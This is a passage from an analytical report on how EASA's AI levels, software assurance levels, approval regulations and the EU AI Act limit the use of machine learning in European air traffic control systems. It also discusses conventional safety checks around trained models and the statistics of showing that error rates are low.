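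The AI level implied by SESAR's automation level is least reliable for 2035. The plan lists speech recognition, attention guidance and better trajectory prediction among the means of reaching SESAR level 2. A trained model for any of these would usually be EASA level 1A, because it recognises, highlights or predicts something and leaves the decision to the controller. If a conventional program then proposed and carried out the solutions, Europe could meet its SESAR level 2 target with few systems that are clearly EASA level 2A.

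No target mentions level 3, although the plan's roadmap includes it as a stage of development. Hendrickx gives a reason for avoiding it as a long-term arrangement. One route to full automation is to automate more and more functions in all traffic, which inevitably leads to a stage where operators monitor highly automated decisions. Maastricht chose to bypass that stage by fully automating simple traffic first and then expanding the range of traffic covered. This is attractive because a busy supervisor often cannot check every decision. But under the Master Plan's definition, a level 4 system returns to level 3 whenever the controller intervenes, and it also requests supervision when it reaches the limits of its scope. Maastricht's route can reduce the time controllers spend supervising, but they still need to be good at it and will get less practice.

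The fixed AI level could also complicate the transition. In the early 2030s, a provider might buy a platform designed for SESAR level 4 and use it at level 2 until it has enough experience. This is a cautious start on SESAR's scale, but EASA could class the platform as 3A from the first day if its trained level 4 functions are already installed, even if they are switched off. The provider would then need approval for a kind of automation it did not yet intend to use. Suppliers could avoid this by adding the level 4 functions later.

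## How safety criticality and approval rules limit what may be used

A system's AI level depends on how much authority it takes from the controller and is a poor measure of how much harm it could do. EASA addresses potential harm through the software assurance level (SWAL), which sets how rigorously developers must build and check air traffic software, from 1 (the strictest) to 4 (the lightest). The AI level and the SWAL together determine what an applicant must prove. Under Issue 2, EASA does not yet accept machine learning in any part of a system that needs SWAL 1 or 2.

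### How the AI level and the SWAL select the objectives

In Chapter D of Issue 2, EASA lists about 130 objectives and the AI levels at which each applies (every level from 1A to 2B, 1B and above, 2A and above, or 2B only). It also shows how strictly each objective applies at each assurance level. The applicant should satisfy the objective, should satisfy it "with independence" (someone other than the person who did the work verifies it), or may choose whether to satisfy it.

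The safety assessment sets the SWAL according to how serious the effects of a software failure could be and how likely a failure is to lead to them. The same program can therefore need SWAL 3 in one control centre and SWAL 4 in another, for instance if the second has a backup that would catch the error.

EUROCONTROL's network for predicting climb rates can illustrate both kinds of mark. The flow-planning version below is EASA's own use case, and the other two are invented:

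| Version of the network | AI level | SWAL |
|---|---|---|
| Flow planning: improves forecasts of how busy the airspace will be | 1A | 4 |
| Conflict display: its predictions also warn en-route controllers of conflicts | 1A | 3 |
| Conflict advice: the tool proposes a turn for each conflict as well | 1B | 3 |

Moving from flow planning to conflict display changes only the SWAL. The applicant faces the same end-user objectives but can skip less of the work on the model. Suppose that describing the preliminary architecture of the trained part were optional at SWAL 4 and expected at SWAL 3. The applicant would then have to add that description, even though the network had not changed. EASA also considers additional safeguards more likely to be necessary as a model is used in more critical functions.

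Adding the advice changes only the AI level. The training data and network tests can stay the same, but the objectives on explanations for the end user now apply, so the developers have to work out what a controller needs to know about each proposed turn. If the tool also sent turns by itself under supervision (2B), the teaming objectives would apply too.

### Which functions the limit excludes

EASA does not allow any item inside the "AI/ML constituent", the part of a system that contains the trained model, to require software assurance level (SWAL) 1 or 2. Designers of conventional systems can sometimes justify a lower assurance level for an item by adding redundancy, but EASA rules this out for items inside the AI/ML constituent.

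Unsupervised learning may be restricted more tightly, to SWAL 4 only. The note in Chapter D that sets the general limit does not give a separate one for unsupervised learning, so a developer whose model groups similar flights without labelled examples should confirm with EASA which limit applies before planning for SWAL 3.

The limit is stricter on the ground than in the air, judged by EASA's own table. The table puts SWAL 2 in the same column as level C of the aircraft equipment scale, but EASA excludes only levels A and B for aircraft. A trained model could therefore be used in a cockpit at level C but not in a control room at SWAL 2. EASA does not explain the difference where it sets the limit. The reason may be that an error in a control room can affect dozens of aircraft at once, but a good safety assessment should already account for that.

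No function is excluded by name, since the SWAL depends on each safety assessment. The last three rows of this table are therefore estimates:

| Task of the trained model | Possible effect of an unnoticed error | Position under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting climb rates for flow planning | Staff misjudge how busy a sector will be | Open, at SWAL 4 in EASA's use case |
| Calculating the spacing of aircraft before landing | An aircraft flies into strong wake turbulence | Open if the airport's assessment confirms the expected SWAL 3 |
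| Suppressing conflict alerts it rates as false | The controller misses a real conflict | Doubtful where controllers depend on the alerts |
| Producing the controller's only picture of the traffic | Aircraft appear in the wrong place | Probably excluded |
| Choosing and sending turns that nobody checks in time | The system creates a conflict | Probably excluded without an independent check |

The last row shows how the limit on criticality also restricts the AI level in practice. The less a controller checks, the more likely an error is to reach an aircraft, and that likelihood helps determine the SWAL. A 2B system that resolves conflicts is therefore more likely to need SWAL 1 or 2 than a 1B tool that proposes the same turns. For now, EASA's 2B guidance may be most useful for tasks where a mistake does limited harm, such as transferring aircraft to the next radio frequency.

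SafeTeam's assistant fits the limit well because its separate screen is not safety-critical. Maastricht's ARGOS also fits it well because machine learning would only supply predictions.

Neither of EASA's later texts is known to lift the limit. EASA told Halldale that NPA 2025-07 also restricts the criticality of AI systems "initially" and does not permit safety-related systems to keep learning in operation. EASA did not name a SWAL in those comments. Its announcement of Proposed Issue 3 mentions no change to the limit. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the draft would allow ready-made models, including large language models, but only under strict limits on criticality.

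### Putting a conventional check around the model

Developers can try to keep safety-critical work out of the trained model. Suppose the model wrongly proposes turning the eastbound airliner five degrees left, which would bring it within 1 mile of the northbound one instead of 3. A conventional program calculates the result of every proposed turn and blocks any that leaves less than 5 miles. The model's error then causes a delay of a few seconds but does not reduce separation. The checking program might need SWAL 1 or 2, but it contains no machine learning, so developers can build it in the usual way.

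The applicant would still have to show that this arrangement respects the ban on lowering assurance levels, which covers items inside the AI/ML constituent. If the checking program is outside the constituent, the applicant can argue that the model never needed SWAL 2, because its errors cannot reach an aircraft unchecked. EASA could object that this amounts to lowering the level. The argument is stronger if the safety assessment includes the check from the start than if the developers add it after the model has failed to qualify.

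The check must also cover missing proposals. If the model proposes nothing, the airliners continue towards each other, so the program must detect that the conflict has no proposed solution and warn the controller in time. If the program relies on climb rates from a trained network, the proposal and the check can both be wrong for the same reason.

In its building block on safety risk mitigation, EASA similarly suggests monitoring the model's output, disabling the AI-based system when the output is unacceptable, and returning to a traditional backup. The end user may also get a switch to turn off a function whose errors have become distracting. EASA does not allow these measures to make up for an incomplete safety assessment, poor information security or unmet ethical objectives.

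### The route to approval for a ground system

Three European regulations apply to a ground system before controllers can use it:

| What needs approval | Regulation | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation that designs or produces the equipment | (EU) 2023/1769 | EASA |
| The equipment | (EU) 2023/1768 | EASA, for a certificate; the approved organisation or the service provider, for other equipment |
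| The change to the provider's operations | (EU) 2017/373 | The provider, and its competent authority if that authority reviews the change |

The manufacturer of a 1B tool that detects conflicts and proposes turns would first need EASA's approval as a design organisation. This approval system is new. EASA's *NPA 2025-06* (2025), which updates the guidance for it, draws on the agency's experience of issuing the first approvals and developing certification procedures.

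The tool would probably need a certificate from EASA, since the regulation requires one for equipment that controllers use to separate aircraft or to communicate with pilots. For equipment such as radars and navigation aids, an approved organisation can declare that the design complies. The remaining equipment needs a statement of compliance, which the service provider can issue. EASA's *NPA 2025-10* (2025) updates two sets of detailed technical specifications, one for certificates and declarations and the other for statements of compliance.

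Before switching on a certified tool, a provider must assess under Regulation 2017/373 whether its operations will be acceptably safe with the tool, including the new procedures and the controllers' training. It notifies its competent authority, usually the national aviation authority, which decides whether to review the change. The authority considers how severe the consequences could be and whether the provider's safety argument is complex or unfamiliar to it. A provider's first machine-learning tool would probably be reviewed, in which case the provider would have to wait for approval before using it.

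Different approval rules apply to EUROCONTROL's climb-rate network when the Network Manager uses it, because the Network Manager does not control aircraft. The Network Manager carries out a safety support assessment, which shows that its service will behave as specified under the stated conditions. The control centres that use the service have to judge what this means for their own traffic. The Network Manager's competent authority is EASA rather than a national authority.

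According to EASA, existing regulations already allow for Level 1 and Level 2 AI on the ground, but the official guidance on how to comply may need to change. EASA lists the parts on software assurance, monitoring a change after its introduction, and training the technical staff who look after the equipment. Until it is updated, a provider has to use guidance that assumes conventional software to persuade its authority that it complies.

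EASA expects the provider's organisation to adapt too. The provider should watch operational data for signs that safety margins are shrinking, set up an AI ethics review board, let authorities audit its AI-based systems and make sure that controllers' licences take account of AI. It also has to consider attacks such as poisoned training data and "sponge examples", which are inputs that make a model compute for so long that the service fails.

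Models that learn from local data complicate this route. EUROCONTROL's COAST service trains the runway-spacing models on each airport's records, so two airports can run the same software with different learned parameters. A certificate could cover the software and the training method, and each airport's change assessment could cover the parameters. That division seems sensible, but the airport's authority would then have to judge the parameters, on which the safety of the spacing depends.

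Retraining raises a similar difficulty, because if a provider retrains a model every winter, each new version is another change to assess. EASA told Halldale that under the NPA developers would train new versions offline and introduce them through a controlled and documented process. In Issue 2, EASA asks applicants to set target values, thresholds and evaluation periods in advance for monitoring the system in service. Such limits, for example a maximum average error in predicted climb rates, could make the yearly assessment much shorter.

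Providers also use software away from the control room, for example to design sectors. In its 2026 conference paper, EASA suggests that AI-based tools of this kind may need no qualification of their own if people fully and independently verify the output. It suggests that a tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk if people rely on its output in safety-related work without such a check.

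### HUCAN's case for assessing people and technology together

Examining equipment and operations separately creates a problem for human-AI teaming. EASA examines the tool when it certifies the equipment, and the provider examines the staffing and procedures later. But a controller's ability to stop a bad turn in time depends on both. For example, a designer might assume that each controller supervises 10 automated flights, and a provider might later plan for 20.

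HUCAN, the SESAR project on certification, aims to develop a single framework that covers technical reliability and human factors for highly automated air traffic systems. It has examined newer approaches to certification and how levels of automation could make development and certification more precise. Using levels this way is attractive because each level defines the controller's role, so an authority could ask for evidence that controllers can perform it.

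However, providers are likely to start with the functions whose level of automation was ambiguous in HUCAN's own trial. If authorities tied their requirements closely to the level, two applicants with similar tools could face different requirements. Levels would be more useful for starting the discussion about the controller's role, and then for setting testable limits on the controller's workload.

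### NPA 2025-07 and Article 108 of the AI Act

EASA's first rulemaking proposal on AI responds to the EU's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight and robustness. Article 108 of the Act brings these requirements into aviation indirectly, by amending the regulation that underlies European aviation safety rules. When the Commission adopts detailed aviation rules on AI systems that are safety components, the requirements "shall be taken into account", as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 108*. The duty falls on those who write the rules and leaves them some freedom to adapt the requirements to aviation.

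EASA describes NPA 2025-07 as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. It covers only data-driven AI at Levels 1 and 2, so it would not apply to a purely rule-based conflict resolver. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), EASA also wants to encourage "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas".

These specifications are generic, and a second proposal is supposed to connect them to the rules for each aviation domain. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* gives 2026 as the planned year. For air traffic, the link to domain rules matters more than the generic text, because providers and manufacturers work under the three regulations above. EASA's terms of reference for the rulemaking task list all three, and the regulation on controllers' licences,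 among those the agency intends to amend.

The second proposal had apparently not appeared by September 2026. In its conference paper that month, EASA listed its recent AI work, including NPA 2025-07 and Proposed Issue 3, but no second NPA. An applicant should check whether EASA has published it since. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a presentation by Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, places the rulemaking task in a phase that runs until 2027, so a short delay would still fit the overall plan.

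### What the AI Act's postponement changes

In July 2026, the EU postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), these duties apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as certain biometric systems, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they belong to regulated products.

Aviation gains less time than these dates suggest. The same regulation makes Article 108 apply from 27 July 2026, so the Commission already has to consider the requirements whenever it adopts relevant aviation rules. For most purposes, the Act does not directly bind high-risk systems in products covered by the sectoral laws listed in Section B of its Annex I, and the sectoral rules are to incorporate the requirements instead. A manufacturer of such a system therefore has to watch for the date of the aviation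 rules, which EASA is not required to finish by August 2028.

Air traffic equipment may not fall under Section B, because the entry for aviation refers to aircraft, in particular drones and the equipment for controlling them remotely. This makes little difference to the design requirements, which apply to ground systems through the aviation rules either way, but it could matter for trials. The 2026 regulation lets member states allow real-world testing of high-risk systems under Section B if they first adopt a framework for it, and a provider whose equipment falls outside Section B could not rely on that permission.

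The European Union also applied the duty to take the requirements into account to seven more articles of the aviation regulation. Two cover the rules for air traffic controllers and their training, and others cover aerodromes and air operations. EASA can therefore no longer treat controller training separately when it brings the AI Act into aviation.

Another amendment narrows the definition of a safety component. A component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended solely for user assistance, efficiency or automation do not have one. A tool for spacing aircraft before landing would probably still meet the definition, even if its supplier argued that it exists only to increase the number of landings, because the definition also includes any component whose failure endangers people, and spacing aircraft too closely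 can do that. The climb-rate network is more likely than the spacing tool to fall outside the definition if staff use it only for flow planning.

### What commenters said about the proposal

Reactions published by Halldale differ on how far the rules should go. CAE, which makes flight simulators and trains pilots, welcomed the proposal as a set of technology-independent requirements that could support AI across aviation, including air traffic management. The European Cockpit Association wants humans to remain the only decision-makers and warns against rules that could be read as giving AI systems even limited operational authority in safety-critical work.

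That position is compatible with Level 1 and with 2A systems that only carry out a person's decision, but it conflicts with 2B, in which the end user keeps only partial authority. The association has reason to object now because the definition of 2B will outlast the temporary limit on criticality. EASA could answer that, for now, the limit already keeps most 2B systems away from safety-critical work.

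The association also considers "black box" systems unsuitable and demands that regulators hold AI to the same standards as any other aviation system. The demand could mean the same level of safety, and EASA agrees with that, since its conference paper states that introducing AI cannot lower safety expectations. It could also mean the same kind of evidence, which a neural network can hardly provide because nobody can trace its individual parameters to requirements. In that case, the demand would exclude EUROCONTROL's climb-rate network, even where a conventional program checks each prediction.

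### Whether the limits confine AI to minor functions

EASA's limit allows AI in some tasks that matter for safety. The runway-spacing tool, at an expected SWAL 3, falls within the limit, and controllers use its output to decide how closely aircraft follow one another to the runway. Supporters of faster adoption can object that EASA admits AI only where it matters least, but this objection is stronger for functions such as automatic conflict resolution, where SESAR hopes for large gains in capacity and a wrong output could quickly endanger aircraft.

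Excluding AI can also reduce safety. In its conference paper, EASA acknowledges that some AI applications reduce existing risks or allow improvements that conventional methods could not achieve. If a trained model recognised dangerous conflicts earlier than the current alerts do, excluding it would leave controllers with later warnings. The SWAL reflects what happens if the model fails and does not account for accidents it might prevent.

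EASA says it set the limit in Issue 2 because experience with its guidance is limited and some difficult objectives have no accepted means of compliance yet at the highest levels of criticality. It intends to revisit the limit as experience grows.

Experience alone would take a long time to justify the strictest levels. Suppose a frozen model makes dangerous errors at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, a provider needs

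n = −ln(0.05)/λ, or about 3/λ,

hours without a dangerous error. If 60 control centres ran the same model around the clock, they would collect about 526,000 hours a year:

| Error rate to demonstrate | Hours needed without an error | Time with 60 centres |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 5.7 years |
| 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million | 571 years |

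These rates are examples and do not correspond to particular SWALs. The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that staff notice every dangerous error and that traffic and weather stay much the same. Much of the count would have to start again after each retraining.

Providers can gather some of this experience without exposing aircraft to the model's errors. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that Proposed Issue 3 allows "shadow operations", in which a system runs to collect real-world data. Engineers could run a conflict resolver this way, hide its output from controllers, and compare its solutions with what happened. Learning how controllers respond to its advice would still require a simulator or a cautious trial.

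The missing means of compliance are therefore the more serious obstacle. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, points out that EASA sets objectives for defining the conditions in which a model must work, but regulators offer no guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting them. For a climb-rate model, for example, a developer has to decide how many flights in very strong winds are enough, and an authority has to decide whether to accept that number. MLEAP, EASA's research project on approving machine learning, studied practical methods for answering such questions, including methods for judging whether data are complete and whether a model generalises.

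On present evidence, EASA is right to keep trained models out of SWAL 1. An error there could contribute directly to a collision, and neither service experience nor the available methods can yet show that such errors are rare enough. The case for excluding models from SWAL 2 is weaker, since EASA accepts them at the aircraft level it places in the same column as SWAL 2. EASA could first open SWAL 2 to designs in which an independent conventional program checks every output, and state in advance how many hours of operation and which test results it would accept.
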